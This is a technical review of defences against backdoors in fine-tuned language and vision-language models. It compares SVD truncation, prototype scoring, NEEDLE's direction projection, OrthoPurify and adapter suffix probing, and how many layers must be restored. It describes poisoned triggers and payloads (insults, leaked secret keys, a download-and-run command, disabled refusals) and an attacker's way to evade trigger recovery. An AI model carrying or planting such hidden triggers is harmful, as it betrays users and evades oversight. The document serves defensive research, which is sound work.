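For harmful requests, removing just one component of W₁ worked best, and each further deletion made the model less safe. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmless replies to only 25% of these requests, and the clean examples taught it to refuse them. The later components may hold part of this learned refusal. Deleting one component did far better here than restoring the whole connector could, because full restoration would have removed the learned refusal along with the backdoor.

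In the paper's recovery results for the refusal backdoor, adding the largest component to the clean weights produced an attack success rate of 0.0%. Adding the three largest to both matrices produced 75.4%, compared with 91.80% for the original poisoned connector. Removing one component of W₂ could disable most of this backdoor, but adding one component was not enough to recreate it.

The singular values alone would not have exposed any of the backdoors. The largest component accounted for less than half of ΔW's squared norm for the harmful-request backdoor and about 20% for the others, and no singular value stood out. *ProjLens* also looked for hidden units in the connector that respond unusually strongly or often to triggered images and found none, so a defence that deletes individual units would have had no obvious target.

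The changes in the connector's output better fit the idea of a simple function. *ProjLens* applied the SVD to these changes, image by image, and found that clean and triggered images shift in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92. For the refusal backdoor, that direction decodes into words such as "I" and "m", as in "I'm sorry". The size of each image token's shift correlates closely with the norm of its incoming features. *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger changes these norms and so changes how far the tokens move.

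If that is right, the direction also affects clean images, and so does deleting it. Poisoning raised a length-adjusted probability of the refusal sentence on those images from 13.30% to 50.87%, even though the model still answered normally.

### Choosing components with a prototype

In ProtoPurify, the scoring method in *Plato's Form*, the defender first simulates attacks. For each one, they fine-tune two copies of the base model with the same settings, one on clean data and one on the same data with a backdoor, and subtract the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's. They average these differences over several attacks to get a prototype, which estimates what backdoors in this kind of model have in common. The defender builds prototypes from different datasets and uses the one most similar to the suspect model's ΔW.

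The method leaves the lowest layers alone and repairs each matrix above them in four steps:

1. Decompose ΔW into its singular components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.
2. Take the matching part P of the prototype and score each component by cᵢ = |uᵢᵀPvᵢ|, which measures how strongly the prototype maps vᵢ to uᵢ.
3. Select the components whose score is at least μ + ησ_c, where μ and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in this matrix and η is a setting.
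4. Multiply the selected singular values by 1 − α, leave the others unchanged, and add the result to W0.

The score does not depend on the singular value, so the method can delete a small component and keep a large one. For the earlier weight change with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a prototype with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the larger component, along (1, 1), scores 0 and the smaller one, along (1, −1), scores 2. With α = 1, the repair deletes the smaller component, whereas truncation by size would delete the larger one.

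The table shows results for SST-2, the film-review dataset, before and after the repair. BadEdit installs its backdoor by editing weights directly. CBA's trigger has several parts that must appear together, and VPI's trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

| Attack | Llama3-8B: ASR | accuracy | Mistral-7B: ASR | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 9.3% | 95.4% → 92.5% | 100% → 10.7% | 91.4% → 87.0% |
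| BadEdit | 93.2% → 9.3% | 95.1% → 92.5% | 97.4% → 9.6% | 95.1% → 85.5% |
| CBA | 100% → 4.4% | 95.7% → 91.3% | 68.2% → 16.5% | 92.5% → 89.3% |
| VPI | 100% → 16.3% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 100% → 22.0% | 96.8% → 92.9% |

*Plato's Form* claims an ASR below 10% and an accuracy loss below 3% in its abstract, but its detailed results are more mixed. Across five classification datasets, four attacks and two models, ASR was below 10% in 16 of the 40 cases and reached 33.1% in the worst. Accuracy usually fell by less than five points, and by 9.6 at most. The method still did better than most of the other methods tested. *Lethe*, which merges the suspect model with a clean one, left an ASR of 0.3% to 85.8% in the same tests.

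The method also worked on open-ended conversation, even with prototypes built only from classification tasks. For three attacks on each model, it reduced ASR from 59.5–100% to 6.0–9.0%. Once the prototypes exist, repairing a model takes 5 to 10 minutes, but the prototypes only work for models with the same architecture.

Most of the benefit depends on subtracting the clean copy when building the prototype. *Plato's Form* also tried prototypes that measured the backdoored copy's change from the base model. That change includes what the copy learned about the task, so the method deletes useful task knowledge. On SST-2, these prototypes left an ASR of 45.9% to 73.5%. On an emotion dataset, they brought ASR close to zero for some attacks but left the model unusable, with accuracy no higher than 24.4% for any attack.

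The attack success rate falls as α rises, and the paper recommends values from 0.9 to 1.0, where the exact choice matters less. The edit multiplies the selected components by 1 − α, so values above 1.0 reverse the components instead of removing them, and accuracy quickly collapses.

### Truncating a small poisoned adapter

Fu and Gao tested the simplest version, which deletes the largest component without scoring. Their main model is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with rank-8 LoRA adapters on all seven linear matrices in each of its 24 layers, or 168 adapters in total. They trained the adapters on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned instructions end with a trigger that looks like a code comment, "/* cf_debug_mode */", and the payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

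The ASRs given earlier, 100% with the exact trigger and 60.4% across 20 suffixes, come from twelve new prompts. On 50 unseen instructions with the same suffixes, the ASR was 70.3%. The suffix tests show that this small model had learned to respond to many endings resembling the trigger as well as to the trigger itself.

Deleting the largest singular component from the adapter in every module reduced ASR from 60.4% to 0.0% and the norm of the adapters' B matrices by 35.56%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a set of reference answers, was 31.17 afterwards. This was worse than the 24.59 obtained by removing the adapters entirely, which leaves the base model with no fine-tuning. The smaller cut described earlier, along directions chosen for their response to suffixes, left a perplexity of 23.33.

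Deleting one component is also a large cut in this setting. A rank-8 adapter has only eight components per matrix, whereas a fully fine-tuned matrix in a large model can have thousands. Fu and Gao found that the adapter's largest component holds 44.6% of ΔW's squared norm on average.

Their comparisons with other deletions give mixed support for the idea that the largest component is special. One alternative is to delete some of an adapter's eight internal channels, each a column of B with its row of A. Deleting the channel least active on clean inputs left an ASR of 49.2%, and deleting the one most sensitive to the trigger left 28.7%, so a singular component was a much better target than a single channel. But deleting two channels at random left only 5.4%, with a much smaller reduction in the norm (13.40%). The backdoor was fragile if a random deletion could nearly remove it, so a zero ASR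 after a large cut is weak evidence about where in the weights it was.

### Why size does not identify harm

The SVD orders components by how much they contribute to the norm of ΔW. What the defender wants to know is how much each one contributes to the payload when the trigger is present. To a first approximation, that contribution is

σᵢ · (p·uᵢ) · (vᵢ·a)

where a is the activation that enters the matrix on a triggered input, and p measures how the payload's score changes with the matrix's output. Ranking by size uses only the first of these factors. If a large component has σ = 3, p·u = 0.2 and v·a = 0.1, it contributes 0.06. A smaller component with σ = 1, p·u = 0.8 and v·a = 0.9 contributes 0.72, which is twelve times as much. The defender can't calculate p or a without knowing the payload and the trigger.

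Zhong and Raghunathan found a real example of a smaller component that responds to the trigger. In a model whose trigger switches off refusals, one direction cleanly separated triggered prompts from others, whether or not the request was harmful. It belonged to the twelfth-largest component of its matrix, so deleting the top five would have left it in place. Their monitor can track 20 directions per matrix without damaging the useful ones, whereas deleting 20 components would remove a lot of ordinary learning.

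Large components often hold ordinary learning. When Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model label the leading directions of three popular chat models, about half to two-thirds of the labels mentioned multilingual text. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5.5% of the labels mentioned refusals, so deleting that model's largest components as a defence could make it less safe.

Fu and Gao saw a similar effect when they applied their backdoor removal method to a clean adapter. The method removes, from each module, the direction in which the adapter responds most strongly to added suffixes. In poisoned adapters, this direction lies close to B's largest singular direction, with a median cosine of about 0.9 even when the suffixes are harmless phrases such as "thank you". Fu and Gao argue that this happens because multiplying by B amplifies its largest singular direction whether or not the adapter is poisoned. The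 clean adapter had taught the model to give short answers, averaging 56.0 characters compared with the base model's 140.8. The edit raised the average to 119.2, removing most of the learned style.

The useful task and the trigger can also share a component, and then no ranking of components can separate them. In Fu and Gao's poisoned adapter, the squared cosine between the main trigger direction and the main clean direction averaged 0.5473 across modules, compared with an expected 0.125 for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space. *Plato's Form* gives indirect evidence from much larger models. When a simulated attacker tried to protect a backdoor by enlarging the components most similar to the prototype, a factor of 1.5 reduced clean accuracy to 48.3%, and a factor of 2 made the model's text incoherent. Those components therefore affected ordinary behaviour as well as the backdoor.

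Even the prototype's scores do not clearly indicate a backdoor. In *Plato's Form*, components averaged 0.491 in clean models and 0.540 in models poisoned with CBA, a difference well within the spread of either group. The average for BadEdit models was 2.108, so direct weight edits are easier to detect from these scores than this kind of data poisoning. Yang and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a clean fine-tune, which also avoids ranking components by size. If the backdoor is spread over many components, as in one of Fu and Gao's models, the defender may have to remove most of the adapter anyway.

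A small example shows why the SVD can fail to separate a task from a backdoor even when the two respond to completely different inputs. Suppose the task reads an input direction t, the backdoor reads a direction b at right angles to it, and both write to the same output direction u. With the task three times as strong, the weight change is

ΔW = 3utᵀ + ubᵀ = u(3t + b)ᵀ

This matrix has only one singular component, and its input direction is a blend of t and b, so deleting the component removes both the task and the backdoor. If the defender knew b, they could remove only the part of ΔW that acts along b. This would leave ΔW(I − bbᵀ) = 3utᵀ, which fully preserves the task.

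## The case for projecting out a backdoor direction

A defender has to know the backdoor's direction to delete only the backdoor's part of a shared component. Three methods from 2026 therefore estimate a direction before editing the weights. One compares triggered responses with ordinary ones, one compares the suspect model with a clean fine-tune, and one measures how an adapter responds when extra words follow a prompt.

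### Estimating a direction from triggered responses

Kim and colleagues describe a method called NEEDLE in a preprint from October 2026. The defender knows the trigger, so they can take 100 ordinary prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each and let the backdoored model answer all 200. At every layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens that the model generates. Let μ_t be the average for triggered prompts and μ_o the average for ordinary ones. The method takes the difference, removes the part of it that lies along μ_o, and scales the result to length 1:

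δ = μ_t − μ_o

b̃ = δ − (μ_o·δ / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o

b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖

The vector b is the backdoor direction for that layer. It is orthogonal to the average activation on ordinary prompts, so projecting it out leaves that average unchanged, although activations on individual prompts may still lose a component along b.

This estimate needs an adjustment when the payload is a refusal. The model then refuses triggered prompts but answers ordinary ones, so δ would mostly measure refusal. Kim and colleagues therefore generate one answer to the untriggered prompt and feed it to the model after the prompt both with and without the trigger, so that only the trigger differs between the two averages.

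On both models tested, projection worked best when the backdoor direction was averaged over all generated tokens. On Gemma-3-4B, projecting out this averaged direction left the attack success rate (ASR) at 5.5%, compared with 78.5% for a direction taken from the first generated token and 100% for one taken from the last prompt token. On Qwen3-4B, the corresponding rates were 2.5%, 26.5% and 9.0%.

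The directions also correspond to words related to the backdoor. When Kim and colleagues translated them into vocabulary items, the direction for a backdoor that makes the model insult users gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the direction for one that inserts a secret key into code gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Fragments of the trigger word "BadMagic" also appeared. Random directions gave unrelated words.

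### Deleting the backdoor without deleting refusals

The simplest repair replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − bbᵀW, where b is the unit-length backdoor direction. On Gemma-3-4B with the insult backdoor, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, from 47.5% by 14 points, because b overlaps with refusal directions.

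Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the refusal directions they want to protect, using 100 refused responses to harmful prompts paired with 100 compliant ones. The average difference within pairs gives one direction, and an SVD of how the individual pairs differ from that average gives three more. These four orthogonal directions form the columns of a matrix R.

The defender can see more overlap with four directions than with one. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the cosine between b and the average refusal direction was 0.11, but between b and the four-dimensional space it was 0.40. Kim and colleagues also checked that the extra directions affect behaviour. Deleting all four from the activations at one layer of Gemma cut the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 95.3% to 18.0%, while random changes of the same size left the refusal rate between 56.3% and 81.3%.

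The edit then uses the part of b that lies outside the refusal space:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W₁ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Since u is at right angles to every column of R, multiplying by Rᵀ gives RᵀW₁ = RᵀW, so the edit doesn't change what the matrix writes along the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying by bᵀ gives bᵀW₁ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix writes nothing along b. Both results hold whenever u is not zero, that is, whenever b does not lie entirely inside the refusal space.

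Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8). A matrix writes the output (1, 1), which has a component of 1.4 along b. The ordinary projection changes the output to (0.16, −0.12), which removes the component along b but also reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE has u = (0, 0.8) and changes the output to (1, −0.75). This also removes the component along b, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, but it leaves the refusal component at 1.

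To do this, NEEDLE must make a larger change, here of length 1.75 instead of 1.4. In general, the change is 1/‖u‖ times as large as under ordinary projection, so the edit becomes more disruptive as the overlap grows.

Protecting the weights doesn't fully protect the activations, because edits in one layer change what later layers receive. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After editing a layer's attention and MLP output matrices, it measures how far the refusal components have drifted on a set of stored responses. It then fits a small correction to the MLP matrix by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. The correction is not allowed to write along b.

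On the insult backdoor, most of the benefit comes from the wider refusal space, as the next table shows.

| Repair on Gemma-3-4B | ASR | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete b, protect nothing | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protect four, without the correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Protect four, with the correction | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

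NEEDLE does not change the first 11 layers, so it lacks the guarantee that comes from removing one direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether it works.

### How well NEEDLE works

Kim and colleagues tested three payloads: an insult, a stock refusal of harmless requests, and a line of code containing a secret key. They tested each payload with two alternative triggers, either the word "BadMagic" anywhere in the prompt or a sentence at the start of the prompt giving the current year. They installed all the backdoors with rank-8 LoRA adapters. The table compares NEEDLE with OSFT (overwrite supervised fine-tuning), which also requires knowing the trigger and trains the model to answer 100 triggered prompts normally.

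| Payload | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B: before | NEEDLE | OSFT | Qwen3-4B: before | NEEDLE | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult | year | 100.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | year | 100.0% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret key | BadMagic | 98.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
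| Secret key | year | 98.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

NEEDLE left an average ASR of 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen across the six backdoors, lower than any of the four fine-tuning defences. Its lead over OSFT comes entirely from the secret-key backdoors; OSFT did as well or better in seven of the eight other cases. The secret-key comparison is uneven, because the payload appears only when someone asks for code, and NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts while OSFT trained only on general instructions. OSFT might have done much better if it had trained on triggered coding prompts.

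NEEDLE does have an advantage on side effects. On the Qwen model with the refusal payload and the year trigger, OSFT raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.2% to 18.7%, while NEEDLE raised it to 2.9%. NEEDLE lowered scores on five general benchmarks by less than 1% on average for each model. Its average effect on safety is less informative, because one backdoor skews it. Qwen's harmful-response rate fell by 3.74 points on average across six backdoors, but it fell by 28.5 points on one and rose by about 1.2 points on average on the other five.

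Kim and colleagues then tested larger and fully fine-tuned models. ASR fell from 100% to 0.50% on Gemma-3-12B-IT. On Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B models in which the attacker had trained every weight, it fell from 100% to 5.00% and 2.00%, respectively. Harmful responses rose by at most 2.54 points. In the fully fine-tuned models, ΔW does not have to be low-rank, yet removing one direction per layer still nearly stopped the backdoor. However, all three tests used the insult payload with the "BadMagic" trigger, which was already an easy case on the smaller models.

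### Working back from a recovered trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to find it before using NEEDLE. Khilar shows that this is sometimes possible from the weights alone. The method scores how strongly the suspect model's early layers respond to each vocabulary token, then compares these scores with those from a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

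That token may be only part of the trigger, which can be several tokens long. The defender can try likely phrases containing the token until one activates the payload. The evidence for this search comes only from a synthetic task and models of up to about a billion parameters.

An attacker who knows the scoring method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the search failed on both test models at every penalty strength. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy did not change. A repair that relies on the token recovered by the search would then start from the wrong token.

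Trigger-vector subtraction, which researchers proposed in October 2025 for the image-and-text model CLIP, also uses a known or reconstructed trigger. The defender fine-tunes on triggered examples, treats the resulting weight change τ as an estimate of the backdoor, and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights, giving W′ = W − λτ. The defender must choose λ because subtraction requires the right size as well as the right direction, whereas a projection removes everything the matrix does along a direction, regardless of size.

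### Finding directions that clean training does not use

To use OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, a defender needs the pretrained weights and a few clean examples, but not the trigger. As in *ProjLens*, the attacker has fine-tuned the connector of an image-and-text model.

The method starts by comparing how poisoned and clean fine-tuning change the weights of the same pretrained connector. Yang and colleagues take the five largest input directions of each weight change and measure the principal angles between the two spaces these directions span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. If one space is the x-y plane and the other is the x-z plane, the angles are 0° and 90°, because the planes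 share only the x axis.

Across six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the angles between the poisoned and clean weight changes were below 30°, but one was always above 70°. The two changes therefore have most directions roughly in common, but the poisoned one also has a direction that clean training barely uses. Yang and colleagues call this direction hijacking because the singular values of the two changes are nearly identical. The backdoor direction takes the place of one that clean training would have used for the task, rather than adding a large new component to the weight change.

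This helps explain why ranking components by size works badly. If the singular values look the same with and without the backdoor, no rule based on them can detect it.

A defender rarely has a fully trained clean version of the suspect model. Yang and colleagues instead use a pseudo-benign model, which they make by training the pretrained connector on the clean examples for only 2 to 16 steps. The weight change from training is the sum of the gradient updates. If the examples come from the same kind of data, the updates point in similar directions, so further training mostly increases the size of the change without altering its direction. After two steps with eight examples each, the hijacked directions found this way had a cosine above 0.97 with those found from a fully trained clean model.

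The full repair has four steps:

1. Compute ΔW for the suspect connector and for the pseudo-benign one, in each layer.
2. Put the five largest input directions of each into matrices V_s and V_p, and take the SVD of V_sᵀV_p = P·diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₅)·Qᵀ.
3. For every angle θᵢ above 50°, multiply V_s by the matching column of P. This gives the hijacked directions, which form the columns of D.
4. Subtract ΔW·DDᵀ from the suspect weights.

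The threshold of 50° falls in the gap between the shared and hijacked directions. The last step is the single projection described earlier.

The attack success rate fell to near zero for all six attacks. Yang and colleagues also found that at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along the hijacked directions remained after other defences, including pruning and clean fine-tuning, compared with at most 17% after OrthoPurify. Clean fine-tuning would do little to alter a direction that clean inputs barely activate.

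The method searches only the five largest directions of the suspect change, so it would miss a backdoor in a smaller one. It also treats any direction that the clean reference lacks as part of the backdoor, so it could delete a useful skill that the suspect model had learned but the defender's clean examples don't exercise.

### Why one hijacked direction does not rebuild the backdoor

Yang and colleagues found that the hijacked directions alone produced only a low attack success rate. In *ProjLens*, adding only the largest components to clean weights restored most of a backdoor, which seems to conflict with that finding.

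Different reference weights don't explain this, because both papers measure the change from the connector's weights before the poisoned fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues use the clean fine-tune only to choose directions within that change. If they had subtracted it instead, their "components" would have been parts of a different matrix from the other paper's.

A more likely explanation is that the two tests kept different parts of ΔW. Its largest components include directions that the backdoored model shares with a clean one, which Yang and colleagues deliberately left out. The *ProjLens* results for the refusal backdoor fit this explanation, since the largest component alone restored nothing, but three components in each matrix restored most of the attack. The backdoor apparently needs some ordinary task directions to turn the trigger's signal into a sentence. The papers used different payloads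 and training data, so this explanation is still an inference.

The backdoor needs the hijacked direction, but that direction alone is not sufficient to produce it. This helps a defender, because a repair only has to break one necessary part. But most of what the backdoor uses remains in the weights after the repair.

### Measuring how an adapter reacts to a suffix

Fu and Gao apply projection to LoRA adapters, whose weight change is βBA with a fixed scaling factor β. The defender takes 12 clean instructions and adds each of six suffixes to them, giving 72 pairs. For an instruction x and suffix s, let z(x) and z(x+s) be the average activations that enter the module. The adapter's output then changes, apart from the factor β, by

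d = BA·z(x+s) − BA·z(x) = B·a, where a = A(z(x+s) − z(x))

Here a has only eight entries, one for each of the adapter's internal channels. For any suffix, the change d is a combination of B's eight columns, so the defender is searching an eight-dimensional space even though the module's output may have thousands of dimensions.

The method stacks the 72 differences, subtracts their average and takes the SVD. Let u be the output direction along which the differences vary most. To stop the adapter from writing along u for any input, the defender multiplies its whole output by I − uuᵀ:

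(I − uuᵀ)βBA = β[(I − uuᵀ)B]A

The projection can be applied directly to B, giving B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B and leaving A and the base matrix unchanged. On the small Qwen model with 168 adapters, the whole procedure took 4.8 seconds on a laptop graphics card.

As noted earlier, this edit brought ASR from 60.4% to zero while reducing the norm of the B matrices by 19.02%. On 1,000 queries built from new instructions, it brought ASR from 70.3% to zero. It also brought ASR to zero on larger Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and on InternLM2.5-1.8B, but it hardly affected Spark-X2.6-4B.

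Each module needs its own direction. Fu and Gao also tried one shared direction for all modules with the same output size, but its average cosine with the modules' own directions was at most 0.139. Removing the shared direction therefore leaves at least 98.1% of the squared trigger difference in place (1 − 0.139² ≈ 0.981). The attack success rate (ASR) was 24.2% after this repair, or 9.6% when they matched the size of the cut to that of the module-specific method. Deleting random directions left the ASR at 72.9%, higher than with no repair.

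The poor result for a shared direction fits NEEDLE's use of a separate b for each layer. The residual stream carries information between layers, but different layers can represent the same trigger along different directions.

### Why harmless suffixes can find the direction

The repair can work even if the six suffixes don't include the trigger. Fu and Gao poisoned an adapter with three triggers, each with its own payload, and then calibrated the repair with polite phrases such as ", thank you". The attack success rate on the training triggers fell from 94.4% to zero.

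Their explanation is Theorem 1. Write B's singular values as σ₁ > σ₂ ≥ …, its largest output direction as u₁ and the matching direction among the eight channels as v₁. Let θ be the angle between the adapter's response B·a and u₁. Part (a) of the theorem states that, if v₁·a is not zero,

tan θ ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) · ‖a − (v₁·a)v₁‖ / |v₁·a|

A suffix produces a response close to B's largest output direction, u₁, if B's largest singular value, σ₁, is well above the second, σ₂, and the suffix moves the eight channels at least partly along v₁. This is because B multiplies the part of a along v₁ by σ₁ and every other part by at most σ₂, which tilts the result towards u₁.

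For example, let σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1, and let a suffix move the channels by 1 along v₁ and 2 along v₂. This movement is 63° from v₁. Whatever the suffix means, the multiplication turns it into a movement of 3 along u₁ and 2 along u₂, which is 34° from u₁.

The theorem is weaker support than it first appears. Fu and Gao found that the inequality held for all 11,880 pairs of modules and samples they checked, but it had to hold because it follows from algebra. The strength of the support depends on how small the angle θ is. For polite suffixes, the median value of tan θ was 1.40, an angle of about 54°, so a single suffix in a single module points only roughly towards u₁.

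The direction extracted from all 72 pairs is much closer, with a median cosine of 0.92, or about 23°. The SVD picks the direction of greatest variance, and variance grows with the square of the singular value. At the median σ₂/σ₁ ratio of 0.67, B weights movement along v₁ more than twice as heavily as equal movement along v₂. Part (b) of the theorem covers this case and requires the suffixes to vary enough along v₁ for the direction of greatest variance to stand out.

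The theorem explains why harmless suffixes find u₁, but neither part of it involves a backdoor, so it doesn't explain why deleting a direction close to u₁ stops the payload. That is an experimental finding about these adapters, in which a short poisoned training run apparently made the backdoor one of the adapter's strongest effects. The procedure finds the strongest direction whether or not it carries a backdoor, which is why it also damaged the style of a clean adapter. If an attacker could train a backdoor into a weaker direction, harmless suffixes would find the direction for the useful task instead.

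### Did Fu and Gao test the real NEEDLE?

Fu and Gao also tested NEEDLE and got a much worse result than Kim and colleagues did. On their small Qwen model, NEEDLE left an ASR of 27.5% across the 20 suffixes and 33.5% on the 1,000 new queries. They attribute this to overlap between the clean task and the trigger. They argue that in an adapter with eight channels, protecting the clean direction forces the repair to leave much of the trigger direction in place.

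Their formula shows that they tested a different edit. They take the main trigger direction b and the main direction c of the adapter's activity on clean prompts, subtract from b its part along c, and scale the result to length 1. Calling that direction n, they apply the ordinary projection

B′ = (I − nnᵀ)B

This deletes only the part of the trigger direction that is orthogonal to the protected direction. The part along the protected direction remains. The squared cosine between b and c gives its share of the squared length and averaged 0.5473 across modules, so by this calculation about 55% of the trigger direction's squared length remains.

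NEEDLE measures the output's whole component along b, including the part that overlaps with refusals, and cancels it by changing the output only along u. In the two-dimensional example, Fu and Gao's version turns the output (1, 1) into (1, 0), which still has a component of 0.6 along b. NEEDLE turns it into (1, −0.75), which has no component along b. Both versions keep the protected component at 1.

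The two procedures differ in other ways too:

| | Kim and colleagues | Fu and Gao's version |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | four refusal directions | one direction of clean adapter activity |
| What it edits | whole attention and MLP output matrices, layers 12–34 | the B matrix of the adapter |
| Left along b after the edit | nothing | the part shared with the protected direction |
| Correction for drift | fitted after each layer | none described |

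So the reproduction did not include NEEDLE's actual protection step, and the 27.5% is evidence about a different method. The small size of the adapter does not seem to be the obstacle either, since Kim and colleagues also installed their main backdoors with rank-8 adapters, though in models about eight times as large. They have released their code, so someone could test NEEDLE itself on Fu and Gao's model.

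The concern about overlap is still partly valid. With a squared cosine of 0.5473, NEEDLE's formula would change the weights about 1.5 times as much as ordinary projection does, and the excess could disturb behaviour that nobody chose to protect. The closest case in Kim and colleagues' results is the refusal payload on Qwen, where the backdoor direction had an average cosine of 0.86 with the refusal space. The attacks there had the highest ASRs that NEEDLE left, 11.5% and 15.5%. The edited matrices write nothing along b, so the surviving attacks must depend on something else, such as an error in the estimate of b, a second direction or the layers that NEEDLE doesn't edit.

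## How many layers have to be restored

Suppose two layers of a network respond to the trigger, and either can produce the payload by itself. Restoring only one of them to its base weights leaves the backdoor working, so both have to be restored. Now suppose one layer detects the trigger and passes a signal to the other, which turns the signal into the payload. Restoring either layer then removes the backdoor.

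| Layers restored | Either layer can produce the payload | The payload needs both layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | backdoor works | backdoor works |
| Only A | backdoor works | backdoor fails |
| Only B | backdoor works | backdoor fails |
| A and B | backdoor fails | backdoor fails |

Both patterns occur in real models. In the LLaVA connector that *ProjLens* studied, deleting components from either of the two matrices removed the refusal backdoor, as expected if the payload needs both matrices. In Qwen3-VL's connector, Liu and colleagues had to restore channels in both groups of layers, because restoring only one group left a high attack success rate (ASR).

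### Resetting a window or a growing block

Researchers can look for the layers that matter to the backdoor in two ways. In a single-window reset, they restore a few neighbouring layers, measure the attack success rate (ASR), put the suspect weights back and move on to the next few layers. In a cumulative reset, they start at the first layer and restore one more at a time until the ASR falls.

Single-window resets can miss a backdoor that either of two distant layers can sustain alone. Every window leaves at least one of those layers unrestored, so the backdoor keeps working and someone might wrongly conclude that neither layer matters. A cumulative reset eventually restores both, but it stops as soon as the backdoor fails, so it doesn't test the layers above.

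A cumulative reset also doesn't measure how many layers the defender must restore. Suppose layers 1 and 7 each contain a complete copy of the backdoor. No window of four neighbouring layers covers both, and a cumulative reset succeeds when it reaches layer 7. But a defender who knew where the copies were could restore just those two layers.

Now suppose that layers 1 to 8 each push the output slightly towards the payload. This is plausible in a transformer, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If each layer contributes 1 and the payload appears when the total is at least 2, restoring any four layers leaves a total of at least 4, so the payload still appears. A cumulative reset again succeeds at layer 7, when only one contribution remains, but in this network the defender does have to restore seven layers.

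The same measurements are therefore consistent with a minimum of two layers or of seven. The cumulative depth is only an upper limit on the minimum, and even this reasoning assumes that restoring a layer never strengthens the backdoor.

### Seven, nine and fifteen layers

Khilar ran both kinds of reset, as well as the test described earlier, in which restoring all the scanned weights left ASR at 97%. The scan covered only the matrices that read from the residual stream in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. In SmolLM2-360M, the 32-layer model that Khilar used most, these are 25 of the 224 attention and MLP matrices. The 97% result doesn't show that the early layers are unimportant, because the output matrices and odd-numbered layers between the restored matrices could have kept the backdoor working.

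In the single-window test, restoring four neighbouring layers never removed the backdoor, regardless of their position. In the cumulative test, removing it required restoring layers to a depth of 7, 9 and 15 in three models. Khilar concludes that the behaviour lies in roughly the first eight layers, with redundancy between them.

These three numbers aren't enough to establish a general rule. Khilar doesn't name the models or triggers behind them, or give the ASR at each depth, so the spread could come from the architecture, the trigger or the random start of training. Most of Khilar's models have either 24 or 32 layers. Fifteen layers would be 63% of a 24-layer model or 47% of a 32-layer one, which is hard to call the early part of the network. By the reasoning above, the smallest set of layers that would have worked could be anywhere from two layers to the full depth reached.

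Khilar also gives no clean accuracy for the models after these resets. A model too damaged to answer sensibly would have a low ASR too. Such damage is possible because half the layers are back at their base values, while the other half are still adjusted to work with the fine-tuned values. Without the clean accuracy, we can't tell whether a 15-layer reset is a usable repair.

Projection may need fewer layers than restoration. Khilar's rank-one edit, which removes the recovered trigger token's direction from early layers, left an average ASR of 14% whether it covered layers 0–3 or 0–8. A likely reason is that a restored layer still processes the trigger token as the base model did and passes the information on, while a projected layer no longer responds to the token along the removed direction.

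### Evidence for the early layers

The idea that backdoors depend on early MLPs goes back at least to *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023). Some of the paper's evidence comes from tiny three-layer models trained on strings of positive and negative words. A trigger word makes the model switch from positive words to negative ones. Lamparth and Reuel measured the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words, then replaced each module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger.

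Replacing any one of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words to zero, from 0.35 in one model and 0.23 in another. This matches the pattern in which the payload needs every layer. Replacing the second attention module raised the share to 0.44 and 0.63. Replacing the first attention module reduced it to zero but made the model's output incoherent, so that result is weak evidence about the backdoor.

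Lamparth and Reuel also translated each module's output in the same models directly into vocabulary scores. By this measure, only two MLPs, the first and third, pushed strongly towards negative words. The second MLP was necessary but didn't push towards the payload. Neither test shows how many layers have to be restored, because replacing an MLP's output with an average removes everything the MLP does, while restoration puts back the base model's version.

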